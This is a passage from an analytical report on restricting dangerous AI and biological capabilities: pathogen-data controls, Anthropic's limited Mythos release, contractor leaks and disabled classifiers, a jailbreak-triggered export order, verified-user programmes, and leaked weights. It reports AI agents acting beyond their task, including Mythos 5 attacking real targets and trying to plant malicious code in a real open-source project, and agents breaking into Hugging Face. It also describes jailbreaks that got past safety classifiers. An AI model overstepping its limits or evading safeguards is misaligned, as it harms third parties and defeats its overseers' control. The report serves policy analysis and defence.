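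Both papers anticipate the problem. The one in *Science* recommends expert panels that could lift restrictions during an outbreak, and the longer one proposes removing them for any pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing" outbreak. But that judgment is hard to make early enough. In January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread, so a panel, if it had met by then, would have had to decide whether the outbreak was significant while the evidence was still coming in.

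A week's delay in getting the data could have delayed the vaccine by a week for everyone waiting for it. Designing the vaccine took only days, whereas trials, manufacturing and distribution took many months, but the trials could not start until there was a design to test.

An outbreak exemption would also miss some of the most useful research. According to Pannu, vaccine designers knew which viral protein to target because of years of work on the original SARS virus. Scientists did much of that work when there was no outbreak, and the proposed scheme would probably have placed some of the data in a secure environment. Established coronavirus researchers would already have had access, but a company new to the field might have had to apply during an emergency.

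A faster exemption could start automatically when health authorities report a new virus in people, and continue unless the expert panel ends it. This would have avoided the delay in January 2020. But according to the blog post, open data matter most when the security case for restricting them is strongest. Scientists can't take data back after an outbreak, so AI developers would permanently have detailed results on a virus already known to spread between people.

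Access rules should probably differ by type of data. Genomes and the information needed for diagnostic tests could be public from the first day of an outbreak, since every hospital laboratory may need them. Vaccine and drug developers could get approval in advance to use the most sensitive functional data, so that they could start work immediately without anyone publishing it. Governments would have to set this up and rehearse it before the next outbreak, and the need-to-know plan of 2012 shows how easily such preparation gets neglected.

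### Data from other countries

A restriction in one country does not stop a laboratory in another from doing the same experiment and publishing the results. The foreign scientists might publish with no bad intentions, simply because they believe in open science, and one public copy would defeat everyone else's controls. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules.

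Pannu is hopeful about cooperation between governments because a pandemic virus makes a poor weapon for a state, which would have to protect its own population without anyone noticing. China and the United States should therefore both want to keep dangerous data away from terrorists and lone attackers. The argument is reasonable, but agreeing on rules and letting others check compliance is much harder than sharing an interest. Governments may also want to keep useful biological data for themselves. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily judge what an AI model might learn from datasets that a state or company controls.

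Other developers are already training models on the kind of data that Evo 2 and ESM3 left out. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* describes LucaVirus, a language model built for virus research. Such models could help scientists study new outbreaks. Some restrictions could still be useful, because a small group without a good laboratory can't produce large functional datasets, and controls could deny it data that nobody else has published. But that protection may not last long, and the rules would burden domestic scientists in the meantime.

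RAND researchers accept that restrictions could slow science but still recommend them for the riskiest data. Steph Guerra, lead author on their August 2026 report, told Axios that governments could fund large new datasets for curing diseases and give legitimate scientists tiered access to the parts most open to misuse (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). Funders are well placed to set access conditions because they can do so before anyone collects the data. If the main funders in several countries agreed on common conditions, they could cover many of the largest new datasets without waiting for a treaty.

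### Labels that draw attention

Marking a dataset BDL-4 warns honest scientists to be careful with it, but also reveals to everyone else that experts consider it unusually dangerous. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. The same hazard may have arisen when researchers announced that they were withholding the botulinum sequence. Gathering the most sensitive data into a few secure environments would also give thieves an obvious target.

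The general categories probably reveal little, since governments have published lists of worrying properties, such as greater transmissibility, for years. More specific rules carry more risk, but Bloomfield and colleagues want specific rules so that scientists can apply them consistently.

The board could reduce this risk by publishing the rules without a catalogue of the datasets they cover. Approved researchers could search the catalogue after logging in, and a scientist with a borderline case could ask the board privately. Maiwald and colleagues made a similar choice. They published their findings because they thought people needed to know the limits of leaving data out, but they did not release the models, the filtered data or the code for the later training.

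## Claude Mythos Preview, a model offered only to chosen organisations

Controls on pathogen data are meant to keep a dangerous ability out of AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic had a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could already find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic attributed this dangerous ability to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning, so leaving out a small part of the training data would probably not have prevented it. The company did not release the weights and restricted who could use the model.

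### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Over the previous few weeks it had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. The company wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible before then.

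Anthropic gave the chosen organisations access through Project Glasswing, which began with eleven named partners. Seven were large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom). The others were the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. Anthropic later added partners from time to time.

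Partners could use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, and to run simulated attacks to test their defences. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free usage. After that, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

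These terms were much looser than the select agent rules, which require a background check on every person with access. Anthropic's announcement named organisations but set out no checks on the people inside them. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at these companies probably had access and thought a leak was nearly inevitable (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

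Anthropic restricted the model's use but was open about what it could do. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model, its first for a model it was not selling to the public. This created what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because rivals learned that such a model was possible. But the model's existence had already leaked in March, and software companies needed some warning of what was coming.

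Anthropic was more careful with individual flaws. It described some that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. Nobody can feasibly work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic reveals them, anyone can check that they match and confirm that the company had them when it published the hash. This let Anthropic commit to its claims without helping attackers. The editors of the bird flu papers did not have this option, because scientists can't use a hash to repeat an experiment.

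### Two weeks of unauthorised use

By the time Bloomberg revealed their access on 21 April, the forum members had been using Mythos Preview regularly for two weeks. They belonged to a private group that gathers information about unreleased AI models, and reportedly gained access with the help of the member who worked for a contractor. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and said they were motivated by curiosity (The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026)). According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, they still had access when the story came out.

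Anthropic confirmed much less than this. A spokesperson said the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the activity went any further. The spokesperson did not say how many people were involved or how long they had been using the model.

The access became public because someone who knew about the group spoke to a reporter. Anthropic's statement does not indicate that its own monitoring had caught it. Logging requests only helps if someone notices that the wrong person is making them, and this group's requests may have looked like ordinary work because it came in through an approved contractor and reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks.

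Lindner concluded that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He gave no evidence, and the forum group had a friend inside a contractor, whereas a foreign intelligence service would first have to find such a contact. But a state could try to recruit one, and it would have no reason to show a journalist what it had done.

### What Anthropic disclosed in August

Anthropic described two further failures in its Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026. Both involved the platforms where outside workers talk to its models and rate their answers to help train and test them.

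#### The stolen key

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that gives a program access to a model. They used it to reach models outside their work. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the access route the same day. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that nobody took model weights, reached customer data or broke into Anthropic's core networks.

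This sounds a lot like the case Bloomberg reported. Both came to light in April through an outsider, involved contractors and exposed Mythos Preview for about two weeks. But Bloomberg described a forum group that got in with the help of one contractor, while the Risk Report describes several contractors at more than one firm. None of the accounts of the Risk Report by The Next Web, ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026) and thezvi (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026) identifies the two as the same incident, so they may be one leak or two.

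Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. thezvi agrees that the contractors were unlikely to have been making biological weapons, but worries more that someone may have collected the model's answers to train another model, which closing the account would not undo.

#### Eleven months without biological blocking

The second failure was much larger. Anthropic began using biological blocking classifiers in May 2025 but left the human feedback platforms without them until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Together they had around 133 million exchanges.

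The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so no warnings alerted anyone to the mistake. The outside firms, not Anthropic, had vetted the workers. Anthropic acknowledged that many of these firms could not have screened out even someone trying to make a known biological or chemical weapon, and that such a person could probably have got a job at one of them before April 2026.

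Anthropic then used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check everything the workers had written. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these on the same system. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get a model to do something harmful so that the developer can fix the weakness. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served both good and bad purposes.

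Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is probably right, since making a biological weapon would take far more than a few answers. But the review was weakest for red-teaming, where an attacker was most likely to be. Anthropic singled out red-teaming in its report as a job that would have given a malicious person a way in. Red-teamers are paid to ask dangerous questions, so a real attempt could look just like their work, and staff read only about 8% of the flagged red-teaming transcripts.

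Anthropic also concluded that similar problems it did not know about were now more likely. Its previous Risk Report, in February, had not covered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk at all. The company retroactively raised its February rating for this kind of biological and chemical risk from "very low" to "low". It deserves credit for publishing this, but an outsider could hardly have discovered the gap without its help.

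### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 was for the Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

Fable 5's classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and signs that someone is collecting answers to train a competing model. When they flag a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), more than 95% of early sessions had no switch. On cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 and slightly better than Mythos Preview.

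The split made the restriction much more precise. In April, an organisation had access to either the whole model or none of it. Now anyone could use most of its abilities, and Anthropic could unlock a dangerous one for people who needed it. For example, it planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology safeguards removed but the cybersecurity safeguards still in place, since work such as vaccine research doesn't require a tool for breaking into computers.

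But the public version's safety depended on its classifiers. Anthropic had outsiders test them for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. More than 1,000 hours of testing in a public reward scheme produced no universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic said that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and hoped to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.

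Anthropic began keeping all customers' traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it could look for patterns across requests, since an attacker can split a job into many requests that each look harmless. According to ai.rud.is, the company had already used this method to catch several attackers who had taken over customers' accounts. Businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their traffic had to give up that arrangement to use the new models.

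### The June export order

On the evening of 12 June, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad and included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched off both models for everyone.

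The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government did not publish its letter at the time, but Reuters obtained a copy. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that the letter cited the danger that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models.

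#### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood the finding. As a safety margin, Anthropic had set Fable's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, so a minor jailbreak might get a request through that margin without reaching anything dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight other models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

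Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The comparison is still good evidence about this particular bypass, because an ability that older public models already have can't be a reason to withdraw the newest one. It doesn't rule out that someone could have extended the technique to something worse. The government might reasonably have wanted a few days to find out, but it could have asked for that time without targeting foreigners.

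Nationality was a poor test of who was dangerous. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, while the order excluded foreign security staff at Glasswing companies. Read literally, the order also excluded AISI's British testers, who were looking for weaknesses in the model. Steinbruner had warned in 2012 that vetting readers of the bird flu papers by citizenship could exclude the experts who most needed to read them.

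The order also cut off Mythos 5, although the bypass concerned Fable, the public version. Mythos was much better at hacking, so a government worried about foreign intelligence services had a reason to include it. But its users were organisations that Anthropic had chosen, and they lost their best tool for defence because of a problem with Fable.

#### Was access an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the order was legally unusual. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had concluded that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not clearly have that power yet. A legal technology company with employees in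 Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

Under the department's broader reading, answering a foreigner's question would count as an export, so the developer of any restricted AI model would need to know its users' nationality as well as their purpose. Export law had made it harder to share the restricted text of the bird flu papers with foreign experts, but in Fable's case it cut off users at home as well.

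#### The protest letter

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", asking the government to lift the order. It had more than 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June and nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories included Katie Moussouris of Luta Security and the computer scientist Paul Vixie.

They argued that the behaviour Amazon found also existed in other leading models, and that withdrawing these two hurt defenders more than attackers (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)). Stamos also worried about the precedent, telling Axios that the government had in effect decided American models "can't do defensive security research" (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)). Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it, so a rule against any model that finds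 flaws would also prevent defensive use.

The letter's argument was stronger for Fable than for Mythos. If ordinary models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable to do, blocking Fable achieved little. But the signatories also valued these models because they were better than the alternatives, and an attacker who got past the safeguards would value them for the same reason. The best argument for restoring access was that the researchers' bypass had not unlocked those better abilities.

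#### How access came back

On 26 June the government let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Some of the other Glasswing partners, including international ones, were still waiting while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

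Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming, which made the model less useful to users. Anthropic itself described the behaviour the classifier prevented as routine defensive work.

The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test them before release. It began drafting a shared scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would consider how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. It would have been useful on 12 June, when officials and the company disagreed about whether a real finding was serious, but it would not settle who decides. Anthropic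 wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process, but its promises were voluntary and the June order was not transparent. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

On 6 October Anthropic replaced the separate Glasswing arrangement with a larger programme for security professionals. The main change is that security teams can now apply for access, whereas in April most of them could get it only if Anthropic chose them. The programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and have less restrictive classifiers. Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier. The programme also covers new models, so later versions of Mythos should come under the same terms.

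### How well the restriction worked

Anthropic decided carefully which companies could use Mythos Preview, but overlooked the contractor platforms when assessing risks. As with the smallpox vials in Bethesda, nobody was checking them, even though the organisation took security seriously. It is harder to judge whether similar capabilities are available outside the company. According to ai.rud.is, the freely available GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5, but the site gives no test results. When AISI tested an earlier version of GLM, it was some months behind the best closed models.

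Anthropic's safety policy has formal thresholds for biological weapons and for AI that automates research, but none for hacking, as ai.rud.is points out. The company withheld Mythos Preview based on a judgement it was free to change. I think most people who saw the test results would have made the same decision in April, but a written threshold would make it easier to tell whether the company would do so again under commercial pressure.

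Access to the model began leaking on the first day. No account suggests that anyone took the weights, so Anthropic could cut off unauthorised users once it knew about them. There is also little sign of serious misuse. The cases that Anthropic (2026) described of criminals and other attackers abusing its models between December 2025 and August 2026 all involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This evidence is encouraging but covers only the misuse that Anthropic detected, and the company had learned about the April leaks from outsiders.

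Approved users can also cause security incidents. In late July AISI tested several models on a hacking exercise with internet access and the usual safeguards off. In ten of 122 runs, a model acted against real targets outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI is about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could find, but vetting did not prevent these actions, just as it did not stop Dugway from sending out live anthrax.

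The restriction on the whole model lasted nine weeks, from the April announcement to the release of Fable, but the restriction on its hacking abilities continues. The value of the delay depends on how many flaws defenders repaired in that time. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. The Next Web reports that Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, but a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it. A head start of a few months is probably long enough for a browser that updates itself, but too short for old equipment in a hospital or power station.

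The restrictions hurt legitimate users. Security teams outside the chosen group had no access in April, and smaller firms had to rely on larger suppliers to check the software they used. When Fable arrived, most questions from biologists went to the older model. Then the export order, from a government that thought Anthropic's restrictions were too weak, took both versions away from everyone. This hurt legitimate users far more than anything in Anthropic's original plan.

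### Was the restriction really about safety?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". A company that describes its product as too dangerous to sell gets a lot of attention, and the chosen partners were among the most valuable customers it could have. Lindner, who has no competing model to sell, was unsure how much of the danger was hype.

The model's abilities were real, although the publicity surely helped Anthropic. Maintainers repaired the flaws the model found, and Mozilla reported its own results. Publishing the hashes would have been risky for a company that was bluffing, because it would eventually have to produce details that matched them. OpenAI also uses cybersecurity classifiers on its own models, so it presumably considers the danger real.

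Another suspicion is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the public and presented the shortage as caution. There is some evidence of a shortage. When Anthropic released Fable in June, it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and said it would return it to subscriptions when capacity allowed. Mythos Preview also cost more than twice as much to use as its successors, which suggests it may have been expensive to run. A wide release in April might have been impractical even if the model had been harmless.

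Scarce computing power may well have made the April decision easier, but concern about misuse explains the restrictions that remained after June much better. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model at the same price, so keeping the hacking abilities from the public saves little or no computing power, and the classifiers themselves use some. If capacity had been the only problem, Anthropic could have raised the price or put customers on a waiting list, without blocking requests that many of them wanted to make.

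## Verified-user programmes for cyber and biology models

Project Glasswing began with a short list of organisations that Anthropic had picked. In a verified-user programme, people apply, and the developer gives them as much access to a model's capabilities as their identity and purpose seem to justify. This can reach far more defenders than an invitation list, but the developer has to assess thousands of applicants it doesn't know.

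### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Users who verified their identity ran into fewer blocks when using its models for security work. In April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The company also gave a smaller vetted group GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

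OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses sample requests to illustrate the three levels of access that existed by May. With an ordinary account, GPT-5.5 refused to write code demonstrating a published software flaw. With a verified account, it wrote the code but refused to try it on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do both. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse fewer requests, rather than to be more skilled. A request to test a live website reads the same whether or not the user has the owner's permission, so the developer has to rely on what it knows about the user.

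In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives most defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer blocks, for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds specially trained cyber models for people who look for weaknesses by attacking systems with the owner's permission.

#### What OpenAI checks

OpenAI requires individual applicants to be adults with a paid plan. They go through a government ID check and identity screening (described in Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*), and they need a physical security key to sign in, so nobody can get in with just a stolen password. Organisations apply separately and describe their security work and how they plan to use the models. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", so it may turn down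 applicants who have a real identity and an honest purpose.

Approval takes effect only when an administrator switches on access for particular staff or projects. Users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers. OpenAI monitors use, and in April it warned that customers who wanted it to keep none of their data might face limits on the most permissive models. Approved users still have some requests blocked.

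### How Astra changed the programme

On 1 September OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company planned to release Astra widely with strict safeguards, but at first only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. The group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

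OpenAI expected these safeguards to block some legitimate work, and they are stricter for accounts it considers higher risk. After the staggered release frustrated users, Sam Altman apologised and promised wider access soon (TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*).

Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reported on 5 November that OpenAI was extending early Astra access through Blue to more organisations and individual researchers. But OpenAI's help page, which already covers the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, still lists standard safeguards for Blue users of Astra unless their organisation also has Red approval. For GPT-6.2 Astra, standard safeguards apply unless the organisation both has Red approval and uses it. Individuals can no longer apply for Red, though OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals in August.

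GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, requires another approval. By default, it accepts API requests only from networks that OpenAI has approved. This is a good defence against borrowed credentials like those that forum members reportedly used to access Mythos Preview.

OpenAI has therefore gone back to offering its strongest cyber abilities only to a limited set of approved organisations, which is closer to Glasswing than to OpenAI's plans in April. This is reasonable, because identity checks do not become more accurate as models become more dangerous, and a mistake that was tolerable with GPT-5.4-Cyber could do much more harm with Astra.

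### Anthropic's two programmes

Anthropic has separate verification programmes for security and the life sciences. It acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models block most cyber work. The security programme originally reduced blocks for vetted defenders on the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. Since absorbing Glasswing, it has had three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized (Blanco, *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*, 2026). Every tier includes Mythos, whereas OpenAI keeps its cyber models for Red. In return for fewer filters, users accept closer monitoring (LeMagIT, *Cybersécurité et IA*, 2026).

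Liu reports in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that the Life Sciences Verification Program launched with Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 is also available only to vetted organisations through the verification programmes because, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it is highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology. Having two programmes makes sense because applicants in the two fields have different evidence that their work is legitimate. A security tester can show a contract with a system's owner, but a virus has no owner who could give a biologist permission to study it.

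### A framework for biological tools

The most detailed public proposal for vetting biologists comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The proposal, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), sorts tools into four risk levels. The checks on a user depend on the tool's risk level and on whether the user wants to download the model or only send it requests through an API.

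| Risk level | Example | Who could download the model | Who could use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | A general model of proteins or DNA that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
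| 4 (high) | A model trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory results | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To show a reason for access, the user must also prove their identity more firmly, for example on a video call, and show that they belong to the scientific community through evidence such as publications or conference talks. For a specific project, the developer also checks documents such as a grant and may contact a colleague who knows the plans.

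Carter and Butchello borrowed much of this from companies that make DNA to order. Those companies make additional checks on their riskiest orders and often ask for a signature from the customer's biosafety officer. The framework is based on interviews and a workshop, so it reflects what experts consider workable. Developers have yet to show how accurate the checks are. Small academic teams may struggle to keep up the checks when staff leave, but a shared platform could vet users for many tools.

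### A hospital laboratory and an impostor

Suppose a hospital laboratory in a small country applies for API access to a level 4 tool so it can predict which drugs will still work against a changing virus. A wealthy group that plans to misuse the tool also applies for API access, through a company it has set up.

The hospital has no email system, so its staff use free webmail accounts. Its website is one outdated page. The head of its laboratory has a valid passport and is willing to join a video call, but has never published a paper. The company has its own email domain, a polished website and a manager with genuine identity documents. It has also hired a published scientist who believes its cover story.

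An automated system would probably approve the company and refuse the hospital. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. Their framework therefore lets applicants give a reasonable explanation when the usual evidence is missing. A human reviewer could ring the country's health ministry about the hospital and reverse the refusal. This flexibility does not help detect the impostor, who has all the usual evidence.

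Project documents might not help either. The hospital pays for its tests from its general budget, so it has no grant to show, though its director could confirm the work. The company could produce a funding letter from a foundation the same group controls. A records check like the FBI's clearance of laboratory staff would find nothing if the group chose people with clean records. The reviewer's best chance is to ask someone the company did not suggest, such as a national regulator or a scientist who should know the work.

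The form of access determines how much harm a wrong approval can do. Through an API, the developer might notice that the company's requests don't match its stated project and cut it off, but it couldn't do this after a download. The hospital only needs answers, so API access is enough. When a reviewer is unsure, monitored API access with a low limit on requests seems better than either a refusal or a download.

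The hospital could have similar trouble getting help from OpenAI to secure its computers. Daybreak is not available in every region. If an individual fails the identity check, OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. These limits make it harder for an impostor to learn what to fix, but they also keep an honest applicant from correcting a mistake.

### What the published figures show

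Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced security requests, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model at the time, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for the previous cyber model.

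Blue approval made almost no difference for this kind of work. It does help with more routine defensive tasks, which this test did not measure. The 95% does not measure accuracy, because the test did not check whether the requester had permission. An impostor with Red access would presumably get the same answers as an honest tester.

OpenAI's programme announcements from April to September do not say how many applicants OpenAI refused, what share it refused wrongly, or how many approved users it caught misusing a model. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states only that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Its troubleshooting page discloses a technical fault in the verification process. OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue accounts and invited their owners to apply again, but it did not say how many accounts were affected or whether the fault had let in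 people who should have failed the checks.

Both kinds of error matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. If 10,000 people applied, ten of them impostors, a check that stopped 90% of impostors but also refused 5% of honest people would turn away nine impostors and about 500 legitimate defenders, and let one impostor in. A developer that reported only its total refusals would appear to have stopped about 500 suspicious people, when almost all of them were legitimate.

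Vetting users also can't prevent a model from exceeding its instructions. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a hard problem alongside easy targets it is not allowed to attack. Without extra safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked those targets in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, Riley reports. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never attacked them. These results are encouraging, but the test covers only one kind of misbehaviour, which OpenAI had already seen when it designed the test.

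### Who gets a head start

The 2025 proposal for differential access, which would let vetted defenders use powerful models first, includes several sample schemes. One would give early access and financial incentives to companies that protect critical infrastructure. Another would give many independent security researchers monitored access to dual-use capabilities.

Open-source programmers need time and money, as well as access to models, to defend their software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations working on open-source security.

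Any verified-user programme favours some defenders over others, and at present the developers decide which. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security firm with access can find flaws that its rivals miss and win their customers. OpenAI has a commercial interest too. Fortune reports that the company sees sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue. In August, The Next Web criticised OpenAI's safety framework for governing how capable a model is but not who gets access to it.

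In April, before the "kingmakers" article, OpenAI said it did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised objective criteria and increasingly automated checks. It also states that buying its products does not guarantee access. Anthropic told Axios in June that it was being deliberately conservative at launch and was working on a formal access programme. It had just expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments, and in October it opened applications to security teams.

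Opening applications is an improvement on private lobbying. But OpenAI's reply fits Blue much better than Red, because for Red it still decides which organisations get the strongest tools and judges how much each could contribute to security. Someone has to make that choice while the models are this dangerous. The companies could make it fairer by publishing the criteria for their top tiers, reporting how many applicants they refuse and why, and letting an outside body hear appeals. That body could check confidential evidence about an applicant without publishing details that would help an impostor.

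## Leaked and stolen model weights

User vetting and blocking classifiers protect a model only while the developer controls every copy of its weights. The weights of two well-known models leaked in 2023 and 2024, apparently through people who were authorized to have them.

### LLaMA and Mistral

In February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and shared the weights only with researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, copies were on a public file-sharing network, where anyone could download them.

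Meta could ask websites to take copies down, but it couldn't delete the ones already on people's computers. Each copy was complete and worked without any connection to Meta, and anyone who downloaded the files could pass them on. The plan to send the full bird flu papers to selected scientists had the same weakness.

In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy. Anthropic also relied on its Glasswing partners to control their own staff, but those partners could only send requests to Mythos Preview, whereas Mistral's customer had the model file.

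RAND, a US research organisation, counts one of these leaks, and arguably both, as an irreversible leak of a leading model (RAND, 2024). Both models were weak by today's standards, and Meta let anyone download LLaMA's successor that July. The leak of a model that can break into well-defended computers would be much more serious.

### Why the weight file matters most

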